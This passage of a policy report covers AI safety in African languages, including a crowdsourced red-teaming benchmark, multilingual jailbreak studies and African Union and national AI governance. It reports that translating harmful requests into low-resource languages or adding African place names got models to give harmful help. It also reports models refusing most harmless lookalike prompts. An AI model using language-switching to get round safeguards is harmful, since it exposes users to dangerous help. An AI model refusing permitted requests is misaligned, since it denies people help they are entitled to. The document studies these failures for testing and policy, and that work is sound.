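A public competition produced a much larger collection of African tests. In March 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and Zindi, an African platform for data science contests, invited people to make AI models misbehave in African languages. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 people sent in more than 42,000 attempts. After removing duplicates and weak entries, the organisers kept 4,216 tests by 307 contributors.

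| Language | Share of tests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,410 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 910 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 590 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 390 |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 160 |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 140 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 130 |
| Others | 5.0% | 210 |

These shares reflect who entered the competition and which entries were kept, so they are a poor guide to where the dangers are greatest. Amharic is one of Africa's largest languages but has only about a tenth as many tests as Swahili. The tests cover subjects closer to everyday life than most tests for catastrophic risk do. Harmful instructions and illegal activity are the largest categories, and 7.7% of the tests concern unsafe medical advice.

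The organisers had several AI models grade each entry out of 20 for how clearly the tested model had failed, how original the entry was and how well it fitted its cultural setting. Each entry also had to produce the failure repeatedly. This process can handle 42,000 entries at a reasonable price, but it makes the benchmark depend on AI judges in the languages where they are least reliable.

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the benchmark includes no scores for individual models. A failure rate calculated from the competition would have been misleading, because the organisers kept only prompts that had already made a model fail. Developers can still use the collection to find weaknesses and check fixes. Before signing a contract, a health ministry could also ask the supplier to run the Hausa tests and share the answers.

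### Newer models and the old gap

The fear that AI safeguards have a large gap in African languages dates from 2023. That year, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little digital text, could bypass the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zulu was one of these languages. A second team built MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages including Swahili, and found that models gave harmful answers more often in the low-resource ones. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tests how well open-weight models refuse harmful requests in Somali, describes both findings as background.

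Switching away from English does not always make newer models less safe. Lee and colleagues conclude from their tests that recent frontier models may become more cautious when a request is in Korean. This result may not hold for Yoruba or Amharic, which have far less digital text.

Akinode and colleagues tested AI safeguards with 986 prompts in each of seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. Some prompts were translations from a standard English collection, some were versions of those prompts with African names and institutions, and others came from writers in Nigeria. Native speakers corrected every translation. An AI judge classified the answers to harmful requests as harmful, refused or off-target (neither helping nor refusing). The table shows results for plain requests, with an average over six of the seven languages.

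| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
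| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Average of all 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, switching from English to an African language barely changed the share of harmful answers. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, but an increase in off-target answers accounted for nearly all of the difference. Successive OpenAI models improved in both respects. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 gave fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English.

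Smaller models have not caught up as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in other languages as in English. This matters because a clinic or start-up with little money is likely to choose a cheap model, or a free one that it can run itself.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in tests that included newer models from OpenAI and Google. They tested ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each language, they took up to 250 situations set in a particular country and wrote harmless and harmful requests for each one, so a model could not do well just by reacting to a sensitive topic. Their risk categories draw partly on the African white paper by Samuel Segun, who also co-authored *AfriGuard*, and colleagues.

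OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7% for handling risk in African languages and 98.8% in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7% and 87.8%. The gap was far wider for models that anyone can download. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5% in African languages and 87.5% in English, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2% and 76.0%. *LSR* (2026) similarly warns that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45 to 65% of harmful requests in West African languages.

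Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged these tests, so GPT-5.6 Luna's near-perfect score may be slightly too high. The network's team had avoided using a judge from the same company as the model being tested. Azime and colleagues chose their judge partly because other candidates refused to process the harmful material, and they had people check a sample of its verdicts. A bias of a few points could not explain a gap as large as Llama's.

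Companies have already released newer models than these. Judging by the trend, the newest ones probably do as well or better in the larger African languages, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

### Local subjects and unfamiliar scripts

The subject of a harmful request can affect a model's response more than the language does. Akinode and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 100 harmful prompts translated directly into Swahili, and it gave no harmful answers. When they changed the prompts to refer to African places and institutions, it gave 11. In English, the same change raised the number from one to seven. Safety training seems to cover Western examples better than African ones, whatever language the user writes in. A company that only translated its English tests would miss this weakness.

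Amharic is unusual because it has its own script, Ge'ez. Models process text in small chunks, and they break Ge'ez text into many more chunks than Latin-alphabet text, which may make Amharic harder for them to process. On prompts written by the Nigerian writers, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful or off-target answer 43% of the time in Amharic, compared with 16% in Swahili and 17% in English. Nearly all of the difference came from off-target answers. Swahili was the most consistent African language across models, so the network, which chose it as its only African language, probably got better results than it would have with Amharic or Igbo.

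No test covers more than a small fraction of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts languages into four levels of readiness by the data and benchmarks available for them. Akinode and colleagues left out the languages with the least text because they could not reliably find translators and graders, and they expect their results to understate the problem in those languages. Kinyarwanda, a larger language that AI tools in Rwandan clinics will need, is also missing from both of the largest new tests.

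### Confusion that looks like caution

A tester who counts only harmful answers may mistake a confused model for a safe one, because an off-target answer does no direct harm. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon found this problem in tests of mostly older models. The models refused up to 69% of harmful prompts in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba. Many also understood too little of the Yoruba to give dangerous help, which kept the count of harmful answers down without making the models safer.

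The protection that comes from a model misunderstanding harmful requests weakens as the model improves. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, off-target answers to the Nigerian writers' prompts in Amharic fell sharply, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. The newer model understood more requests and helped with some that it should have refused. A developer who improves a model's Amharic therefore needs to retest its safeguards, even if they haven't changed.

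Poor comprehension is also a problem for people with ordinary questions. Azime and colleagues graded GPT-5.6 Luna's use of language at 86.2% in African languages and 99.0% in English, a much larger gap than in its safety score. A mother who asks in Wolof about her child's fever may get a polite, harmless answer to some other question, which does not help her.

A simple safety score also hides excessive caution. Akinode and colleagues included 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for legitimate ways to get an edge in an online exam. GPT-5.2 refused 72 of them in English and 68 in Swahili. Its low rate of harmful answers came partly from refusing often in both languages.

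Poor comprehension does not explain every failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests, averaged across several model families, fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet the models often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they could evidently understand them. In most of the 23 languages examined, a score based on the models' internal activity ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal was weaker than in English and often did not lead to a refusal.

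The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A model that cannot understand Yoruba needs more Yoruba text in its training, while one that detects the danger but answers anyway may need only additional safety training, which takes far less data.

### Cheaper safeguards

Additional training can help models recognise unsafe requests in African languages, but the gains are uneven. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on examples of requests paired with suitable answers. Its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, on a scale that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. The same training helped a second model, already adapted to African languages, but mainly with requests in English, and it made that model worse at naming the type of harm.

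Separate filters may be a better option for organisations that cannot retrain a model. Most existing filters did badly in African languages, with nearly half scoring 53.1% or less. Some let dangerous requests through, while others blocked harmless ones. In a health service, blocking harmless requests could mean turning away patients who mention drugs or blood. Azime and colleagues built their own filter with 270 million parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. But they trained and tested it on closely related material, so it may do less well on real users' requests.

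A filter also needs to apply the rules of the place where it is used. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) provides whole conversations in ten African languages, each labelled by whether the AI's reply broke a stated policy. A hospital and a bank could use such material to test the same filter against different rules.

### The graders

Nearly all of these figures come from AI judges, whose errors could change the results. To check their AI judge, GPT-4.1, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label 1,500 answers, which five models gave to 50 prompts in each of six languages. GPT-4.1 matched the majority of the human graders 65% of the time, with agreement ranging from 80% on Swahili answers to 57% on Amharic ones. Two newer judges, from Google and Anthropic, raised overall agreement to just under 70%.

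The human graders were also more severe. They labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers in this sample harmful, whereas the AI judge labelled 9.3% harmful across the full set of prompts. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ, but it suggests that the true rate of harmful answers in African languages could be well above the averages in the table. It also casts some doubt on the results of the 4,216 tests in the GSMA's benchmark, since AI judges decided which ones failed.

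Human graders read requests about violence, sexual abuse and other crimes, similar to the material that moderators in Nairobi say harmed them. Azime and colleagues gave their annotators training, extra time and access to support. Akinode and colleagues showed people the hardest examples before they agreed to start, and stayed in contact with them throughout.

Graders' wages are a small expense by the standards of AI development. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 for each answer graded, a rate they agreed with the graders. At that rate, three native speakers could grade one model's answers to every test in the GSMA's benchmark for about $2,500, plus the cost of recruiting and supporting them.

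## What African governments say and do about AI safety

For a few thousand dollars, a government could have native speakers check a model's safeguards in a national language before a ministry bought it, but few African governments have rules that would require this. African governments with an AI policy have written mainly about growth, skills and public services. This makes it hard for their diplomats to press abroad for rules that their own governments have never considered.

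### Counting safety activity

Segun and colleagues report that 11 of the 41 African countries assessed for the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any activity in the area called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". This is the best-known figure on the subject. A South African think tank, where several of these researchers work, published the index in 2024 after looking for evidence of activity in 19 areas of AI policy in 138 countries. Africa had the lowest average score in the safety area.

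The researchers accepted three categories of evidence: government frameworks, such as laws, policies and strategies; government actions, such as running a programme or training officials; and work by non-state actors, including universities, companies and civil society groups. Evidence in one category was enough, so a country could be among the 11 because of a university project even if its government had done nothing.

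Kenya had the strongest result in Africa and was the only country there with evidence in all three categories. Its framework was a passage in the national Digital Masterplan, which stressed that AI systems must be safe and well understood before anyone deploys them widely. The passage also called for more research and for a national AI plan that had yet to be written.

The figure is also out of date because the researchers stopped collecting evidence in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. At least eight African countries have since adopted their first national AI strategy, according to the list in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries.

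The second edition of the index, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, and uses evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The researchers changed their method to separate the existence of a policy from its implementation, so the new results are not directly comparable with the 26.8%. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* puts the average African score at 22 out of 100, against about 35 worldwide. Six African countries scored above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

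African governments have no framework on most of the index's topics, and most of the frameworks they do have are not binding. The researchers found 170 cases in which an African country had a framework on one of the topics, and only 21% of these were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5% of the African indicators have no framework behind them.

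A country can rank high in the index without being able to test AI models, because the index also covers workers' rights, gender, the environment and public services. Nigeria scored 45.93, slightly above Singapore's 45.21, although Singapore helped lead the international network's multilingual tests. The think tank hired one local expert per country to collect the evidence, and some may have searched more thoroughly than others.

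Fifteen African states are missing from the second edition. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* announces a separate index for 2026 that covers all 54 African states, with research by 97 policy fellows.

### What officials say

To study how governments talk about AI, Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. They also examined national strategies and policy frameworks. They give the number of countries these came from as twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the methods section, and their table lists thirteen plus the African Union.

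The researchers read every document in full and coded it by judgment. For each strategy, they recorded the tone, the emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and the amount of detail about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning that the document treats AI as a useful tool that needs management. They also sorted speakers into three groups. Development Champions talk mainly about growth, Governance Advocates put more weight on ethics and regulation, and Strategic Balancers combine high ambitions with serious discussion of risk.

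All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasize development. For example, Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become the continent's AI hub. The strategies vary much more in their attention to safety. The table shows the nine countries for which Iluobe and Selvan coded both a strategy and speeches.

| Country | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
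|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
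| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |

Iluobe and Selvan contrast Morocco, Kenya and South Africa, which stress governance, with Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, which stress adoption. The contrast fits the speeches better than the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy received a higher safety rating than South Africa's, and Nigeria's received the same rating as Morocco's. The occasion of a speech may explain part of the difference, because a minister opening a data centre has little reason to dwell on risks.

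Governments that discuss safety mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Nigeria's strategy goes further than most and includes a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about structural risks such as concentrated power or loss of control. Their conclusion that governments seemingly give these risks "no attention at all" overstates their own evidence. Kenya's strategy raises "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which are both close to Iluobe and Selvan's example of power concentrated in a few companies.

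The sample is small, with about three statements per speaker. Iluobe and Selvan had to leave out some material because of language and translation problems, which probably affected countries that govern in French, Arabic or Portuguese more than others. They have no comparison group outside Africa, so the paper cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than other governments do. They say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first.

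### Cautious words and working institutions

The paper's most important limitation is that it measures what governments say, which other evidence suggests is a poor guide to what they do. Côte d'Ivoire and Ethiopia are Development Champions whose speeches received low safety ratings. Yet according to Le360, the second edition of the index names both among five African countries that recently adopted measures on AI safety. The others are Libya, Morocco and Nigeria.

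In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored 20 African countries on a twelve-point scale for how far they had moved from strategy to implementation. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest. Iluobe and Selvan rate safety in Egypt's strategy as low, but the OECD lists an Egyptian national framework for AI governance and a data protection authority. Egypt has also built Karnak, an Arabic language model for use in public administration, and the OECD reports that its approach includes risk management and rigorous benchmarking. Onunwa and Shehu measured the implementation of AI policy in general, so their scores do not show that Egypt's systems are safe. But a government that runs its own model needs staff who can test it.

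Iluobe and Selvan think Morocco has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. But Morocco is not on the OECD's list of African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, so Iluobe and Selvan may have coded a broader policy document.

### Four governments at the end of 2026

None of the four governments in the table has yet turned its concern about AI into a settled set of rules, but each has a data protection regulator that can act on some uses of AI.

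| Country | National AI policy | AI legislation | Existing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategy adopted in 2025, wider policy in draft | Senate committee wants to shelve the bill | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner |
| South Africa | Framework from 2024, draft policy withdrawn in 2026 | MPs are considering an AI act | Information Regulator |
| Nigeria | Strategy adopted in 2025 | Lawmakers have proposed several bills | Nigeria Data Protection Commission |
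| Morocco | Not in the OECD's list of adopted strategies | Law in draft | National data protection commission |

Kenya came closest to a dedicated law. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would have created an AI Commissioner to register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. It would also have created an AI Authority to set standards and run sandboxes, in which start-ups try out products under supervision, and an Advisory Committee to brief the government on new risks. Penalties included fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings or a share of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as making harmful deepfakes.

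The Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the AI bill in October because it thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, considers this a fair concern, since Kenya's AI companies are mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins, but says the rejection leaves a gap in the law. In early December the committee recommended that the Senate shelve the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

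That policy is not finished either, and officials have described its progress inconsistently. *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that in July the government invited the public to comment on a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies. In September, however, Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT Security Directorate said that officials were still validating the draft and that public participation would begin after ministerial approval, though he may have meant a second round of consultation. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes the meeting where he spoke, which was held in Nairobi to discuss the International AI Safety Report. At the same meeting, Laban Ayiro, the vice-chancellor of Daystar University, said that the consultation needed "the right audience", because people without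 knowledge of AI would give obvious answers. He has a point about technical questions, but people affected by AI, such as a trader whose loan an algorithm refused, may know things that specialists do not.

South Africa's government published a Cabinet-approved draft of its national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist, apparently because somebody had used an AI tool that made them up. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and said that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the withdrawal became official in June.

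South Africa's redrafted AI policy will not be published before March 2027 because the Cabinet must first approve it for public comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). Parliament has not seen the draft either. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs on the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief Parliament on it (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). The same MPs are considering a dedicated AI act, but for now South Africa relies mainly on general laws. The 2024 framework is provisional, and its section on safety and security is mostly about the need for cybersecurity protocols and ways to identify risks.

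Nigeria ranks first in Africa in the second edition of the index, having risen 42 places to 38th globally. Its technology minister, Bosun Tijani, credited deliberate efforts to build inclusive and responsible AI (allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026)), though the change in method may account for some of the rise. The index recognised Nigeria mainly for AI literacy and children's rights, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, and neither involves testing models. Nigeria's AI strategy only states intentions, so a Nigerian who wants to challenge an automated decision has to rely on the Data Protection Act of 2023.

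In Morocco, much of the published work on AI safety comes from the National Human Rights Council, which wants designers to build human rights protections into AI systems from the start. It has set up a scientific committee to carry out its recommendations. The council can investigate and advise, but companies can usually ignore its advice unless a law binds them. *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an allAfrica analysis by Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, reports that Morocco has drafted an AI law and that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled theirs. It argues against copying the European model.

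### Money, staff and existing laws

Onunwa and Shehu found that over half of their 20 countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework. Officials at the OECD workshop said that money runs out after the pilot phase, foreign aid is falling and skilled people leave the country. They also said that responsibility for AI is spread across ministries that have only begun to coordinate. Kenya's bill would have created three bodies, which would presumably have recruited from the same few specialists as the small team Kenya sends to the international network.

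The OECD recommends strengthening existing laws before writing new ones. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A regulator that already has lawyers and inspectors can also start work sooner than one that has only been proposed in a bill.

Kenya's recent experience shows that existing regulators can oversee some uses of AI but may leave gaps. Its data protection office looked into Meta's smart glasses without needing an AI act, but its medical device regulator declined to oversee the AI assistant in Penda Health's clinics. Kenya could close that gap with a short amendment to its medical device rules, without creating an AI commissioner.

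Existing laws are weakest against developers abroad. The OECD mentions that governments could tax revenue earned locally or set conditions for market access, but considers both only partial solutions. Developers would have more reason to meet a condition that models refuse dangerous requests in Hausa as reliably as in English if Nigeria set it than if a country with few customers did.

Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign testing. Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre partly for this purpose, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) uses Kenya and Ethiopia as case studies of weak institutions and recommends that African countries develop national mechanisms for overseeing AI.

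### Why adoption comes first

The simplest explanation is that African governments expect more from AI than they fear from it. Farming employs roughly 45 to 60% of the continent's workforce, and output per worker is several times lower than in rich countries. The OECD thinks AI could help with pests, yields and advice to farmers. It also thinks success depends more on good data, trust and affordable services than on frontier models. An agriculture ministry planning a crop advice service has good reason to worry about inaccurate soil maps before it worries about people losing control of an AI model.

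Optimism also affects which problems officials notice. Iluobe and Selvan argue that once governments have presented AI as an opportunity, safety rules can look like an obstacle. The OECD argues that predictable rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Kenya's senators, however, considered fines and prison terms for start-up founders.

Whether safety rules hold back adoption depends on the rule. Registering and auditing every AI system would be expensive for a small company. Publishing a list of the AI systems the government uses would cost companies nothing, and would let citizens find out whether an algorithm was involved in refusing their pension. Only 18% of the countries in the index's second edition require such disclosure, so this failure is far from unique to Africa. But a shortage of money does not explain it very well, in Africa or elsewhere.

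Some governments also have an interest in weak rules. The Global Center on AI Governance reports documented cases of "unacceptable-risk" AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya and Ghana rank third and fourth in Africa on the same index, so good policy documents evidently do not prevent such cases. A government that values its facial recognition cameras has little reason to quickly pass a law that would restrict them. Better funding would not change that, but pressure from courts or voters might.

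Implementation rates are the clearest sign of governments' priorities. In Africa, 65.5% of policy frameworks on AI-related labour and skills show evidence of implementation, compared with only 20.5% of those on ethics and sustainability. Part of the gap probably exists because running a coding course is easier than enforcing an ethical principle. Even so, governments have concentrated on areas where they expect economic benefits.

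Putting adoption first is reasonable when an AI system can do little damage. It looks more like neglect when a ministry buys a system that decides who gets treatment or a pension without paying for a basic check. For frontier AI, a government could start by assigning two or three officials to read the evidence and work out what the country wants from international rules.

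## The African Union, regional bodies and the proposed African safety institute

A government with two or three officials working on frontier AI cannot follow every negotiation or test many models alone. African governments could share the work through the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. The AU has agreed on a continental AI strategy, and several other bodies have formed around it, but most of them can only give advice or hold meetings.

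### How the Union reaches a common position

An AU position normally starts as a draft by the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat. A technical committee of experts and ministers responsible for the subject discusses the draft, then sends it to the Executive Council, which usually consists of foreign ministers. The most important decisions go to the Assembly of heads of state and government, according to the *AI Roadmap for Africa* by AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency. This roadmap is separate from the Continental AI Strategy.

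The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) went from draft to adoption in about ten weeks. The AU Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work, with technical support from UNESCO. The acknowledgements list contributors from AU bodies for policing, human rights and counter-terrorism, from five regional economic communities, and from outside organisations such as the African Development Bank. They also list Rachel Adams, who later co-wrote the white paper by Segun and colleagues, so that paper's praise for the strategy as "a big step forward" is not entirely independent.

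The Commission had a draft of the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy ready on 9 May 2024. The African Union then scheduled an online meeting for June, with two days for experts and one for ministers. On 13 June the ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July.

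The African Union's continental AI strategy seems to have become less definite about implementation between draft and adoption. The contents page of the *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) lists an implementation plan and a summary of actions and outcomes. The adopted version has neither heading and instead calls for the Commission to develop a five-year plan later.

The AU is an observer at the UN and cannot vote, so it relies on African member states to advance its positions there. Diplomats from the 54 states coordinate through the African Group, with help from the AU's mission. If they agree, they can bring 54 votes to the General Assembly, but each government can still vote as it likes. The AU has a more direct role in the G20, the forum of large economies, which admitted it as a full member in 2023.

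The strategy asks the Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI, including those about "future planetary and existential risks". It proposes a high-level coordination group, workshops to settle common positions before major events, and training for diplomats. It also explains why African governments have had little presence in these debates so far: most meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, governments often do not hear about them in time, the discussions can be too technical for the people available, and many African experts have moved abroad.

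Even a well-prepared common position can lose influence. ICT ministers approved the strategy, but foreign ministries run the UN missions, whose diplomats may know little about it. A text that all 55 governments can accept also tends to leave out the disputed details that negotiators need instructions on. Member states can also make their own arrangements. Ten African states agreed to help found China's AI organisation, and Kenya joined the international network of safety institutes on its own.

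### What the strategy contains on safety

The chapter on safety and security fills two of the strategy's 63 pages. It defines safe and secure AI mainly in terms of cybersecurity: "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot get into a system, no data leaks, and staff find and contain any breach quickly. Segun and colleagues would call this AI security. A translation tool that confuses antibiotics with insecticides could still meet the definition.

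The chapter's wider list of threats includes fraud, illegal surveillance, child sexual abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and failures in critical infrastructure. The drafters credit the list to a British government paper on generative AI, so a document meant to express African priorities relies partly on a foreign risk assessment. They add a military danger that matters in regions with active conflicts. If an AI system wrongly predicts an attack, a government may put its forces on alert, its neighbour may respond in kind, and the prediction may start to come true.

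The chapter lists five actions:

- set up an expert group on AI, peace and security
- build member states' understanding of the same subject
- designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security
- review national cybersecurity
- hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security in Africa

None of the five involves writing or adopting a technical standard, although the strategy's summary promises standards "to ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The chapter also does not require a model to pass any test before a government buys it.

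The governance chapter contains some of the more useful safety measures. It recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use, with details of incidents and how to complain. It also recommends rewards for people who find faults, rules for public procurement, and independent national bodies that can offer redress. Together these would deal with several of the deployment harms that worry Orembo.

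The same chapter proposes a regional ethics board to review research groups' plans for new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The board could be useful to African laboratories that chose to apply. But the companies that build frontier models are abroad, and the strategy gives the board no way to make them submit anything.

### What governments have to do, and how far they have got

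The AU leaves nearly all enforcement to its members, which have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy. They have to write the laws, pay the regulators and decide how strict to be. The Commission can offer model legislation, advice and training. Unlike the strategy, an AU treaty binds the states that ratify it, but ratification is slow. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, took nine years to come into force.

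The strategy names no budget. It calls for AI development to depend mainly on African money, but it also includes plans to ask foreign governments and donors for help with the strategy itself. It proposes a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030.

Work on all the strategy's activities was due to begin in 2025 and 2026, followed by a review in 2027 and the core projects from 2028. The table shows the items most relevant to safety.

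| Commitment | Planned timing | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | Not dated | In use by April 2025, according to the AU |
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | 2025–2026 | Appointed by August 2025 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | 2025–2026 | Apparently not designated |
| Yearly conference on safety and security | Not dated | Still a recommendation in August 2025 |
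| National AI strategies | 2025–2026 | 19 countries by 2025, up from 6 in the AU's 2024 count |
| Midterm review | 2027 | Not yet due |

An AU press release carried by Future Media News (2025) describes the implementation plan as a way to help governments put AI into their development plans. Segun and colleagues report the appointment of the expert group. The AU has also continued to raise AI with politicians. A high-level meeting at an Ethiopian technology fair in 2025 drew participants from over 40 African countries, according to AU-PIDA, the website of the AU's infrastructure programme.

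The count of 19 national strategies comes from Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, a record of a 2025 forum session. The increase is large, but several governments had begun drafting before the AU adopted its own strategy, so they might have finished without it. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan technology envoy, said at a later roundtable that most African governments lack comprehensive AI policies and the technical staff to carry them out (Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*).

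So far, the AU has done best at tasks it can complete by holding a meeting or appointing someone, but the safety centre would need a budget and a decision about which country hosts it.

### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa is a Kigali-based alliance of African governments and companies that works with the AU but is separate from it. It announced the Africa AI Council in February 2025, according to Broadcast Media Africa's *Africa AI Council Launched To Drive Continent's Position In Global AI Economy* (2025). The Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali that April, endorsed the council. In November, Smart Africa's board formally established it and named its 15 members.

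The council's job is to give the board "strategic, actionable recommendations", according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release. It cannot make rules, but the board it advises includes 42 African heads of state and the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board.

Seven of the council's members are ICT ministers from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight, who are called independent, include senior staff of Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the Gates Foundation, as well as Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, and Chenai Chair, who directs a centre for African language technology. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU ran the selection, which drew more than 400 applications.

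The Africa AI Council's members include Google and Microsoft. This suits a council that wants to attract investment, since both companies know what would persuade them to build a data centre, but it is less suitable for a body that judges the safety of their models. The council's six themes are infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not listed, though governance could include it. ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* similarly describes the council's tasks as digital transformation, innovation and policies to speed up the digital economy.

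The summit that endorsed the council had a similar slant. The University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation* reports that Kiito Shilongo, who convened a webinar on public participation in AI, pointed out that the summit was invitation-only and aimed mainly at companies and regulators. Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the summit's declaration.

The council has left little public record of its work since its members took office, and it does not appear to have issued recommendations on safety. Meanwhile, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective on 1 December 2026 to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). Some might have expected the council to do this work.

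### Regional frameworks, advisers and a training school

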